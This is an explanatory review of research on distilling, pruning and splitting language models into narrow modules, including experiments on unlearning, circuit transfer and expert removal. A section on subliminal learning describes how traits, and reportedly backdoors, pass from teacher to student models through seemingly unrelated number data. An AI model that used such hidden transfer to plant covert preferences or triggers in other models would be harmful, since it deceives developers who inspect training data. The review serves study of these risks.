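Networks normally use a temperature (T) of 1. Suppose a teacher sees a photograph of a BMW and gives "BMW", "garbage truck" and "carrot" scores of 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the order is the same but the wrong answers get a larger share.

If p(T) and q(T) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, the loss is

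L = (1 − α)·T²·H(p(T), q(T)) + α·H(y, q(1)),

where H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, y puts all the probability on the correct label, and α sets how much the label counts. Lowering the first term is equivalent to lowering the KL divergence from the teacher, since the two differ only by an amount that the student can't affect. The factor T² compensates for gradients that shrink as the temperature rises.

Now suppose the student's scores are 4, 1 and 1, so it gives garbage trucks and carrots the same probability. The table shows how strongly different targets push each of its scores up or down (the negative gradient, including the factor T²).

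| Target | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label only | +0.09 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Teacher at temperature 1 | −0.04 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| Teacher at temperature 2 | −0.05 | +0.18 | −0.13 |

Training on the label pushes all wrong answers down equally, while training on the teacher's probabilities also separates them from one another, more strongly at higher temperatures. The student learns which mistakes are reasonable, and so learns something about how the teacher generalizes. At very high temperatures, the student is effectively trained to match the teacher's raw scores, including very low ones that may be mostly noise. For a student with only 30 neurons per layer, Hinton and colleagues found that temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher or lower ones.

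"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested the method on handwritten digits. The large network, called the teacher, misclassified 67 test images. A smaller network misclassified 146 when trained on the labels alone, but only 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at temperature 20.

They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias towards answering "3", a single adjustable number, was far too low. After they raised that number to the value that worked best on the test set, the student misread only 14. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. Similarly, limiting the training inputs to one task doesn't guarantee that a distilled module learns only that task.

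### Three sources of training signal

A student can learn from the teacher's outputs, from its internal states, or from the teacher's assessment of the student's own attempts.

A student can train on text that the teacher wrote (hard labels) or, as in the loss above, on the teacher's probabilities (soft labels). Soft labels contain more information per example but aren't always accessible.

Training on internal states adds a penalty when the student's activations differ from the teacher's. The two networks may have different numbers of layers and neurons, so researchers have to decide which parts to match and how to compare vectors of different lengths.

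In on-policy distillation, the student generates the training text itself. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave a student the first 64 tokens of a document and let it continue. The teacher then computed next-token probabilities at every position, and training lowered KL(student‖teacher). This direction of the divergence heavily penalizes the student for putting probability on tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability. The student also trains on contexts that follow its own mistakes, which may never occur in text generated by the teacher.

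### Evidence about size, not location

When a student is trained only on a teacher's outputs, the loss depends on the student's answers to the training inputs, not on how it computes them. Suppose the teacher adds numbers from 0 to 99 column by column, carrying where necessary. A student that memorized the sums of all 10,000 pairs could reach the same loss as one that learned this procedure. A student that did learn to carry could still do so in different layers and represent the digits differently.

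Like the small adders in the AdderBoard contest, a successful student therefore sets an upper limit on how large a model must be to produce the behavior, at least on the inputs tested. It doesn't show whether the behavior is located in one compact part of the teacher, in several parts or throughout the network. We can call the student a small model with the capability, but not a part of the teacher, a circuit or a sheaf.

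A student's failure is weaker evidence about size, because training may miss a solution that the network has room for. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with image classifiers by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher, so that the teacher's own weights were a perfect solution. Yet the student agreed with the teacher on only 79 percent of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 percent after 5,000. When the student started from a mixture of weights, 37.5 percent from the teacher and the rest random, agreement rose to nearly 100 percent. With 25 percent teacher weights, training still ended in a poor solution.

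### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues used the term "fidelity" for a student's agreement with its teacher, to distinguish it from accuracy. On handwritten digits, a small student agreed with its teacher on over 99 percent of test images once it had enough training data. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the highest agreement with a teacher made of five networks was about 86 percent, though they tried many ways of varying the training images.

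Some of that agreement did not come from copying, because two accurate networks agree whenever both are right. As a control, Stanton and colleagues also distilled students from an unrelated teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Showing that a student has copied its teacher therefore requires this control, or at least a comparison on the questions the teacher gets wrong.

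Matching the teacher more closely didn't always make the student more accurate. When teacher and student were the same size, students trained on little data were more accurate than the teacher, but they became less accurate as they matched it more closely.

Later results are mixed on whether students that match their teacher more closely also perform better. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that the students that gained most from distillation tended to agree with the teacher most when datasets were small and the student and teacher had the same design, although agreement never reached 100 percent. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made students' responses more like the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but this similarity had no statistically significant correlation with the students'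 performance. A student's performance is therefore weak evidence that it reasons as its teacher does.

### Comparing the circuits

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared how GPT-2 small and its distilled student DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers, continue a number sequence embedded in short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." In each model, they kept the attention heads and MLP layers whose ablation lowered the margin between the right number and a wrong one by at least 20 percent.

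Both circuits passed the usual tests. Ablating everything else reduced the margin by 19 percent in the teacher and 20 percent in the student, while ablating the circuit itself left both models slightly favoring the wrong number. But the student had no counterpart to one of the teacher's early heads, which attended to earlier, similar items in the sequence. The student also used a single component for other functions that the teacher divided among several, and it depended more on each component.

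Haskins and Adams found similar changes in a BERT pair and a Llama pair, and on the indirect object identification task. Some of the greater dependence on individual components is expected, because a model with half the layers has fewer of them. The missing head is better evidence that a student can reproduce a teacher's behavior without reproducing every step of its computation.

### Transferring a chosen circuit

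In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) trained student models directly to reproduce the teacher's mechanism. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the students had 1 and 3 billion parameters. The tasks were to track which object is in which box and to infer where a character in a story believes an object to be. Earlier research had described circuits for both.

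Wadhwa and colleagues first ablated each head in the student and the teacher, then paired the heads whose removal left the two models with the most similar accuracy. This pairing is rough, and they call it heuristic. For example, a head whose removal lowers the student's accuracy from 72 to 70 percent could be paired with one whose removal lowers the teacher's from 85 to 70 percent, although the teacher's head matters far more to its model.

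They then compared each pair with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of inputs, it records how similar a head's outputs are for every pair of inputs, and checks whether the teacher's head and the student's head have the same pattern of similarities. The result runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't require vectors of equal length. The loss was

L = L_task + λ Σ (1 − CKA),

where L_task measures errors against the teacher's answers and the sum runs over the paired heads. Training changed only the student's circuit heads, 11 to 15 percent of its total. The table gives accuracy in percent. The teacher scored 85 on the boxes and 76 on the beliefs.

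| Training | Boxes, 1B | Boxes, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 72 | 55 | 58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 75 | 78 | 60 | 63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 73 | 77 | 59 | 62 |
| Same, plus CKA on whole layers | 74 | 79 | 59 | 63 |
| Same, plus CKA on matched heads | 77 | 82 | 64 | 65 |
| Same, plus CKA on randomly paired heads | 58 | 63 | 49 | 49 |

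Matching the right heads helped the students, while matching random heads left them worse than before training. Matching whole layers worked nearly as well on some tasks, so the advantage of choosing individual heads is modest.

Accuracy doesn't show whether the mechanism transferred, so Wadhwa and colleagues examined the 1-billion-parameter student on new box problems. The average CKA of matched heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone. The loss rewarded this increase, so it mostly confirms that the training worked. Two other changes are more informative because the loss didn't directly reward them. The student heads matched to the teacher's main object-finding heads put 56 percent of their attention on the correct object, up from 37 percent (44 percent with answers alone). The correlation between each student head's importance and that of its partner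 in the teacher also rose, from 0.18 to 0.55 (0.27 with answers alone).

The student's internal workings therefore became more like the teacher's, but remained far from identical. The method also requires a known circuit in the teacher and a student that can already do the task a little. It strengthens and redirects an existing mechanism more than it creates a new one.

### Abilities that stay behind

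Training a student on outputs alone can also be useful because some of the larger model's abilities may not carry over. Unlearning methods try to remove an ability from a trained model, but they tend only to suppress it, and a little further training brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a suppressed ability would pass to a student.

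In one experiment, a 100-million-parameter model was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the ability to remove. An identical network was trained on the English alone for comparison. Two students, the bilingual model itself and a network with random weights, were then trained to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages. Both came to match them almost perfectly.

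Lee and colleagues then trained all the models on Korean for up to 500 steps, using several learning rates and recording the worst case. The formerly bilingual student relearned Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the model never trained on Korean. So two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same outputs can differ greatly in what they can do after a little training.

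A teacher trained on perfectly filtered data is rarely available, so they also applied three existing unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled each result into a randomly initialized network of the same size. Every student relearned Korean more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes almost as slowly as the filtered model. The same approach removed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, though it worked less well when the unlearning method had damaged the abilities to be kept. Because the students were as large as their teachers, the loss of the ability came from starting with random weights rather than from reduced capacity.

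Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from the unlearned model with its weights shrunk and mixed with noise. Damaging the weights more made the removal more durable but required more training to repair the model. At its strongest, this method resisted relearning as well as filtered training did, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. On Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, it also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but the model's score on general questions fell by an average of 4.88 percent. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the score fell because they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015 percent as much data as the original training.

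### Traits that travel through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-7B to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the instruction.

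Feng and colleagues trained one student model on 25,800 number lists using a rank-1 adapter, a very restricted kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and adds a simple correction to each weight matrix. The student named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time. When the researchers let all the weights change, the figure was 3 percent.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded from a similar contrast that the effect was a by-product of such adapters, but they had used one learning rate for adapters of every size. Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each size, and also found strong transfer when training all the weights, once they had 500,000 number lists. A test can miss a trait that the student has acquired if the test conditions differ from those used in training. One of Nief and colleagues' students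 named the wolf in about 50 percent of its answers when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) as its training, but in only 13 percent when the test had none.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same model can fit those numbers by learning a similar shift, and in that model the shift also produces a preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it generated the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred.

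If this explanation is right, the effect should weaken when the teacher and student come from different models. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models, which suggested that a shared starting point was necessary. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models that differed in controlled ways. They trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model, then counted how many of the other students favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

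| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All these rates were well above chance, so transfer doesn't require a shared initialization, but in Pythia sharing one made transfer much stronger. The largest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. With on-policy distillation, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

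Most of these experiments concern simple preferences, but Feng and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which learned capabilities and backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger) also passed to students. A list of the training data therefore can't establish that a distilled network is "a module for arithmetic", meaning one that does arithmetic and little else. That requires testing the network's other abilities, including whether it regains them unusually fast with further training. Starting the student from random weights and using a teacher unrelated to the student's original model reduce the risk of unwanted transfer, but Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognize threes without seeing any, from the teacher's probabilities alone.

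## Pruning and distillation compared for making a one-domain model

Someone who wants a small model for a single domain, such as Python programming, can train it from scratch on text from that domain, distill it from a large general model, or prune the general model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) compared these options in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They first asked whether training from scratch on one domain works, and found an artificial task where it doesn't.

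### A task that narrow training fails to teach

The task is to compute the parity of a group of bits, which is 1 if the group has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In a small version, the input has three control bits and nine task bits, and each control bit selects three of the task bits. Suppose the task bits are 101 100 011, and the control bits select the first, second and third triple, respectively. If only the first control bit is on, the answer is the parity of 101, which is 0. If only the second is on, the answer is the parity of 100, which is 1. If both are on, the answer is the parity of all six selected bits, which is 1 because three of them are ones. Michaud and colleagues call a question atomic if one control bit is on and composite if several are. The answer to a composite question is always the parity of the answers to its atomic questions, which are 0 and 1 in this example.

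In the main experiment, each of four control bits selected 4 of 64 task bits. In the composite subtask, all four control bits were on, so the answer depended on 16 task bits. The networks had to learn from examples which bits mattered. Forty networks trained on the four atomic subtasks and the composite one in equal shares, and 27 of them learned the composite subtask within 2 billion examples. Another 40 trained on the composite subtask alone, and none learned it within that many examples.

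Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than chance. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4, so the atomic questions split the search into much smaller ones. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network computes the four atomic parities in its first hidden layer and combines them in the second. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and fewer succeeded (19 of 40, or 16 of 40 when the layer was wide enough to match the deeper network's number of weights).

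Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad range of text. But if some valuable skills depend on simpler ones in this way, the practical route to a narrow model may be to train a general one first and then cut it down.

### Entangled subtasks and group lasso

To test pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two composite subtasks, A and B, each with its own three atomic subtasks, then tried to keep A and remove B. They ablated each neuron, measured how much the loss on A changed, and pruned the neurons whose ablation changed it least. Accuracy on A soon fell, but 1,000 more steps of training on A restored it, even in heavily pruned networks. Learning A from scratch takes more training than that, so these networks must have kept part of the mechanism for A.

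The pruned networks often kept part of B's mechanism as well. Even in networks pruned as far as A could tolerate, brief training could restore some of the accuracy on B. Some neurons had a large effect on both subtasks. Entanglement varied with the network's width and random starting weights, and in some networks the same pruning removed B permanently.

Group lasso gave a cleaner separation. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks for another 10,000 steps on A alone, minimizing

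L + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²),

where L is the loss on A, θᵢ is a single weight, and each group g contains one neuron's input weights, bias and output weights. The square root is the length of the group's weight vector, so the penalty is the sum of these lengths.

A small example shows why this penalty pushes all the weights of some neurons to zero instead of shrinking every neuron a little. Suppose two identical neurons, of the kind that outputs zero when its total input is negative, each have a weight vector of length 1. One neuron with weights √2 times as large can replace both. The sum of squared weights, a more common penalty, is 2 in either case. The sum of lengths falls from 2 to 1.41, so group lasso favors the single neuron. Weights used only for B don't lower the loss on A, so the penalty pushes them towards zero.

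After this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune the networks further without harming A, and they could not recover B at any level of pruning. They had also trained the networks for 10,000 steps without B, so ordinary forgetting may have contributed to its loss.

### Even digits and Python

The next comparison used handwritten digits, with the even digits as the narrow domain. The general model had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and was 98.7 percent accurate. To make a smaller network, Michaud and colleagues tried training from scratch, distillation, pruning during group lasso training, and pruning by attribution scores followed by recovery training. They recorded how many neurons and training examples each method needed to reach at least 97 percent accuracy on the even digits.

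For a given network size, both pruning methods needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. They could also produce smaller networks, while the other methods could not consistently reach 97 percent accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. Group lasso was very sensitive to its settings. Pruning quickly, letting accuracy drop, and then training without the penalty often worked best.

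For Python, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters. They removed 50 to 95 percent of the MLP neurons and 50 to 90 percent of the residual stream dimensions, then trained what was left on Python files. The distilled students started from random weights and learned from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also trained other networks from scratch on the same kind of files, without a teacher. At a given size, the pruned networks needed much less data to reach a given loss on Python text than the students or the networks trained from scratch. Group lasso made Llama easier to prune, but pruning without it and then retraining was more efficient overall.

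This comparison is fair for someone who already has a general model, because they don't need to count the data used to train it. It is less fair as a test of pruning against distillation, since the pruned networks started with trained weights and the students didn't. Michaud and colleagues cite work by Turc and colleagues in which students learned substantially better if they had some ordinary training before distillation. Some of pruning's advantage may therefore come from starting with trained weights.

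They also compared pruning by attribution score with pruning at random, and found that the choice hardly mattered after enough recovery training. In one test, they removed half the neurons and 20 percent of the residual dimensions. The network pruned by attribution did better at first, but by the time it returned to the original loss of about 1.3, after 5,365 steps, the randomly pruned network had reached 1.301.

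If Llama's ability to predict Python depended on a distinct set of neurons, removing neurons at random should have done lasting damage. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the relevant features don't seem to be localized in "Python" neurons, at least not in ones that attribution can find. But recovery training may have rebuilt the ability in whichever neurons were left, much as almost any random 1 percent of a model's weights could learn mathematics in Adewuyi and colleagues' experiments. The conclusion is also weakened because the attribution scores were a poor guide to some components. Their correlation with the true effects of ablation, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions, so the targeted choice of dimensions was close to random.

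Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better, and that they did not tune the settings of their language-model experiments for each size. The most important limitation is that they tested the digit and Python networks only inside the chosen domain. The experiments show that these networks are small and good at one thing, but not whether they are bad at other things, since a pruned Llama that predicts Python well might still write passable English.

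They also suggest that a narrow model as strong as a general one may be hard to make by any method if a model's general ability comes from a single unified algorithm. If that ability is instead a large collection of separate task-specific circuits, it should be possible to transfer the relevant ones into a small network.

### Pruning first, then distilling

A pruned network can also serve as the student in distillation, as in Mistral's Ministral models and, earlier, Nvidia's Minitron models. Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth by removing half the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The company chose a continuous block of layers whose removal did the least harm, then distilled the full model into the remaining layers using about 94 billion tokens.

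Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, trained this model further on instructions and then tested it. It scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, which is 49 percent of the full model's score. On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, it scored 15.3 percent, or 34 percent of the full model's score. It also remained far worse than the full model at arithmetic as simple as (7 + 5) − 6, where only the first digit of the answer counted.

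Shrestha and colleagues treat this as only suggestive evidence. The public version of the model predates the later training stages, which included mathematics and code, and the developers reported stronger results after those stages. Mistral's smallest model also beat its parent at competition mathematics, though it was trained on at least ten times as many tokens as Minitron. So reasoning can be recovered after pruning, but 94 billion tokens of distillation may not be enough.

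### Pruning for a language, a domain and a task

Unlike Minitron, the Cus-Prun method in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was designed to make models for a single domain. A user can specify a language, a domain and a task, such as German, medicine and question answering. The method uses a separate set of documents for each. The German documents cover many domains and tasks, the medical ones many languages and tasks, and the question-answering ones many languages and domains. For each set, Cus-Prun finds the neurons whose removal changes their layer's output least. It then deletes the neurons found for all three sets, without retraining the model.

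Zhao and colleagues used this method to remove 25 percent of the parameters of Llama 3 8B for three such requests. The pruned models kept 92 percent of the full model's score on summaries of Korean legal texts, 83 percent on English medical questions, and 94 percent on judging the sentiment of Chinese product reviews. At the same pruning ratio, three earlier methods that also work without retraining did much worse on most of the other tasks Zhao and colleagues tested.

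However, Cus-Prun doesn't produce a narrow model. It deletes a neuron only if the neuron is unimportant for German, for medicine and for answering questions, so a neuron that matters for German poetry is likely to stay. Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the pruned models keep most of their general ability. Averaged over several customized versions of Llama 3 8B, the score on the MMLU examination fell from 63.1 to 54.7 percent. Someone who wanted to remove other abilities would instead delete a neuron if it was unimportant for any one of the three.

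### Removing experts

Mixture-of-experts models come with a division that looks more promising. In these models, a layer has a pool of alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The output for token x is

h(x) = Σ gⱼ(x) fⱼ(x),

where fⱼ(x) is the output of expert j, gⱼ(x) is the weight the router gives it, and the sum runs over the selected experts. All the experts take up memory even though most are idle for any given token. If a domain uses only some of them, the developer can delete the rest.

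Two methods score experts by the size of their contribution, gⱼ(x)‖fⱼ(x)‖, on sample text from the domain. REAP (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025, *REAP the Experts*) averages this number over the tokens the router sent to the expert. EASY-EP (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*) sums it over all tokens, giving more weight to tokens whose vectors the experts changed most. The two methods can therefore rank specialized experts differently. Suppose one expert contributes 0.2 on each of 100 tokens, and another contributes 2 on each of 5 tokens. Their sums are 20 and 10, but their averages are 0.2 and 2. If the tokens have equal weight, EASY-EP ranks the first expert higher and REAP ranks the second higher.

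Dong and colleagues applied EASY-EP to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. They used 25 sample problems from each domain, along with the model's own answers, and kept half the experts without retraining. The versions pruned for each domain averaged 66.6 across eight benchmarks, compared with 67.2 for the full model and 17.4 when they kept a random half of the experts.

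They also tested whether the domains use different experts. For each of mathematics, science and coding, they listed the 128 experts in each layer to which the router gave the most weight. They then removed the experts that appeared on only one domain's list. The first four rows of the table show the results. The last three show what happened when they used EASY-EP to keep the best 128 experts for one domain and remove all the others.

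| Experts removed from DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Those only on the mathematics list | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Those only on the science list | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Those only on the coding list | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |
| All but the best half for mathematics | 79.2 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| All but the best half for science | 64.6 | 70.1 | 53.6 |
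| All but the best half for coding | 38.0 | 39.9 | 61.1 |

The first four rows show a double dissociation, since each removal harmed its own domain and hardly affected the others. But the model kept more than 80 percent of its score even in the domain whose experts were removed, so much of each ability must depend on experts that the domains share. The half-size models in the last three rows lost a lot outside their domain, but the one pruned for science still solved most of the mathematics problems, which confirms that the domains share experts. The loss was nearly total on tasks that require operating a computer, where the mathematics model scored 3.5 and the full model scored 40.5.

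Lasby and colleagues applied REAP to models with up to a trillion parameters. Removing half of Kimi-K2's experts lowered its average score on coding benchmarks only from 63.1 to 62.4. But the sample text used to choose the experts has to come from the right domain. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead, coding accuracy collapsed, in some cases to zero. Dong and colleagues saw the same problem with DeepSeek-R1, which scored zero on both mathematics and coding.

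Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, measured the losses outside the domain more directly. Jha used REAP, with sample text that was mostly code, to remove half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reducing it from 36 to 19 billion parameters. The model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss, rose by 2 percent on code and 131 percent on general conversation. The pruned model solved 89.6 percent of the problems in HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, compared with 89.0 percent before pruning, but its score on MBPP+, another coding benchmark, fell by a statistically significant 4.5 points.

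Jha also tried to extract a coding module more literally, by keeping the experts whose importance for code was highest relative to their importance for general text. The resulting model solved 20.1 percent of HumanEval+, compared with 31.1 percent for a model that kept a random half of the experts. Experts that are equally important for everything get a low score under this method, and they seem to carry out computations that coding needs as much as any other domain does. A working coding model therefore has to include a lot of computation that isn't specific to code.

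Perplexity can also be a misleading measure of a pruned model's ability. The randomly pruned model had better perplexity on code than the full model, 4.82 against 5.38, but solved 58 percentage points fewer problems. Michaud and colleagues judged their Python networks by loss alone. Random and targeted pruning led to the same loss, but the two networks may not write equally good programs.

The best way to choose experts can also depend on the model. With half its experts kept, Gemma-4-26B-A4B solved 76.2 percent of HumanEval+ when the experts were chosen by REAP and 89.0 percent when they were chosen by the total weight the router gave them, close to the full model's 92.7 percent. In Qwen, REAP worked better, and choosing by router weight failed completely when only a quarter of the experts remained.

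After REAP pruned Qwen to a quarter of its experts, the model still solved 78.7 percent of HumanEval+. On the coding problems, however, the full model gave about half of its routing weight to experts that the pruned model lacks. The pruned model must therefore compute its answers differently from the full model, even where the answers are just as good.

Whole experts may not be the right unit to prune. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) locates specialization in particular neurons, within and across experts. Its pruning tests on six models kept a single set of neurons for several domains at once. The models retained 90 to 98 percent of their performance with 75 percent of the neurons, but only 44 to 88 percent with half.

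For someone who only wants to save memory, pruning may not be the best choice. Jha compared it with quantization, which stores every weight in fewer bits. A full Qwen model with about 3 bits per weight took up 17.1 gigabytes and scored higher on MBPP+ than the half-size pruned model, which took up 19.8 gigabytes. The two did not differ significantly on HumanEval+. Pruning did better only when the memory limit would have forced quantization below 3 bits.

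### Why reasoning often suffers more than classification

In their main experiments, Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, choosing the layers that changed their input vectors least. They then trained each pruned model on the full model's responses to about 90,000 prompts. The table gives the average percentage of the full model's score that each pruned model kept. The classification tasks were multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to give the right option the highest probability. The generative tasks were math word problems, two sets of coding problems, and summarization.

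| Model | Classification | Generative tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 47% |

Guessing accounts for part of the gap between MMLU and GSM8K. A model that can only guess still gets about 25 percent on a test with four options, but close to zero on word problems. Qwen's MMLU score fell from about 74 to 40 percent, so it kept more than half of its raw score. Measured from the 25 percent that guessing would give, it kept only 31 percent, about the same as the 33 percent it kept on GSM8K. Guessing does not explain the gap in Llama, where the pruned model kept 98 percent of its MMLU score and 76 percent of its GSM8K score.

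Another explanation is that small errors compound when a model has to write out many steps. If a problem takes five steps and the errors are independent, 96 percent accuracy per step gives 82 percent overall, while 74 percent per step gives 22 percent. To test whether compounding explained all of the lost accuracy, Shrestha and colleagues gave Qwen short arithmetic problems with single-digit answers, which take only one token to write. Accuracy fell from 96 to 37 percent after pruning and recovered to 74 percent with training. Pruning had therefore damaged the ability to calculate, and compounding would make the effect worse on longer problems. Accuracy at supplying a missing closing bracket in a line of code followed a similar pattern, falling from 85 to 40 percent and recovering only to 49.5 percent.

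Even so, the pruned model lost accuracy on word problems mainly because it set up more of them wrongly, not because of faulty arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues had another language model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the full Qwen model and 100 from the pruned and retrained one. Logic errors made up 67 of the full model's wrong answers and 66 of the pruned model's, while purely arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23. But the full model gets only about 11 percent of the problems wrong, and the pruned one about 71 percent. As a share of all problems, logic errors therefore rose from about 7 to 47 percent, and purely arithmetic errors from about 1.5 to 16 percent.

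More training had limited benefits. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of pruned models on the full models' solutions to GSM8K's training problems. On the GSM8K test, pruned Llama reached at most 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the full model, and pruned Qwen reached 65.2 percent, compared with 89.4 percent. Using about ten times as much general training data improved Qwen's mathematics but lowered one of its coding scores, and its average on the generative tasks barely changed.

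Reasoning doesn't always decline more, however. When Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B, its average mathematics score fell only from 88.7 to 85.7, while its multiple-choice average fell from 72.1 to 50.3. GLM-4.5-Air showed the same pattern. Keeping only a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's experts lowered its AIME score from 77.1 to 72.8 and its coding score from 63.3 to 42.5.

The difference may arise because removing layers reduces the number of operations a model can perform in sequence on each token, and even a simple calculation like (7 + 5) − 6 takes two steps. Removing experts leaves the number of layers unchanged and mainly reduces how much the model can store, which may matter more for examinations that cover many subjects. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

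The text used to choose what to remove is another possible reason. Lasby and colleagues and Dong and colleagues chose experts using mathematics problems, while Shrestha and colleagues usually chose layers using general web text. Zhao and colleagues removed neurons rather than layers, but they didn't choose the neurons with mathematics in mind or retrain the models. Their customized Llama models still lost more on GSM8K, which fell from 58.3 to 37.0 percent, than on MMLU. The sample text can't be the full explanation, though, because the Qwen model that reached 65.2 percent after retraining was still 24 points short of its parent, even though Shrestha and colleagues had chosen which layers to remove by testing each candidate on GSM8K training problems.

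## Training networks so that capabilities separate

Nothing in ordinary training makes a network keep its capabilities separate, and pruning and distillation have to work with whatever arrangement results. Several groups have instead changed the training. One method forces nearly all the weights to zero, so that each computation can use only a few connections. Other methods control which parts of the network learn from which text.

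### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the others to zero. They kept all the weights at the start, then steadily reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end.

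A neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from every dimension of the residual stream. In a sparse transformer, it reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few, so spreading a feature over many neurons would use up scarce connections. Gao and colleagues hoped this would discourage superposition. They also gave the model a dense table that helps predict each token from the one before it, so that the sparse weights would not have to memorize common token pairs.

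They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable began as a set, or with "+=" if it began as a string.

To find the circuit for a task, they trained a mask over very small components, which they call nodes. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a single dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node has an adjustable number, and the mask keeps the node if that number is positive. Otherwise it replaces the node's activation with its average over the training text. Training the mask minimizes

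task loss + c · (number of nodes kept),

where c sets the price of a node. As in DiscoGP, the backward pass replaces the on/off step with a smooth curve so that there is a gradient to follow. The program finally looks for the number of nodes that just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. This is an intensive search. For each combination of model and task, Gao and colleagues used 256 pruning runs to tune the settings, and they also rescaled the pruned network's logits to fit the task.

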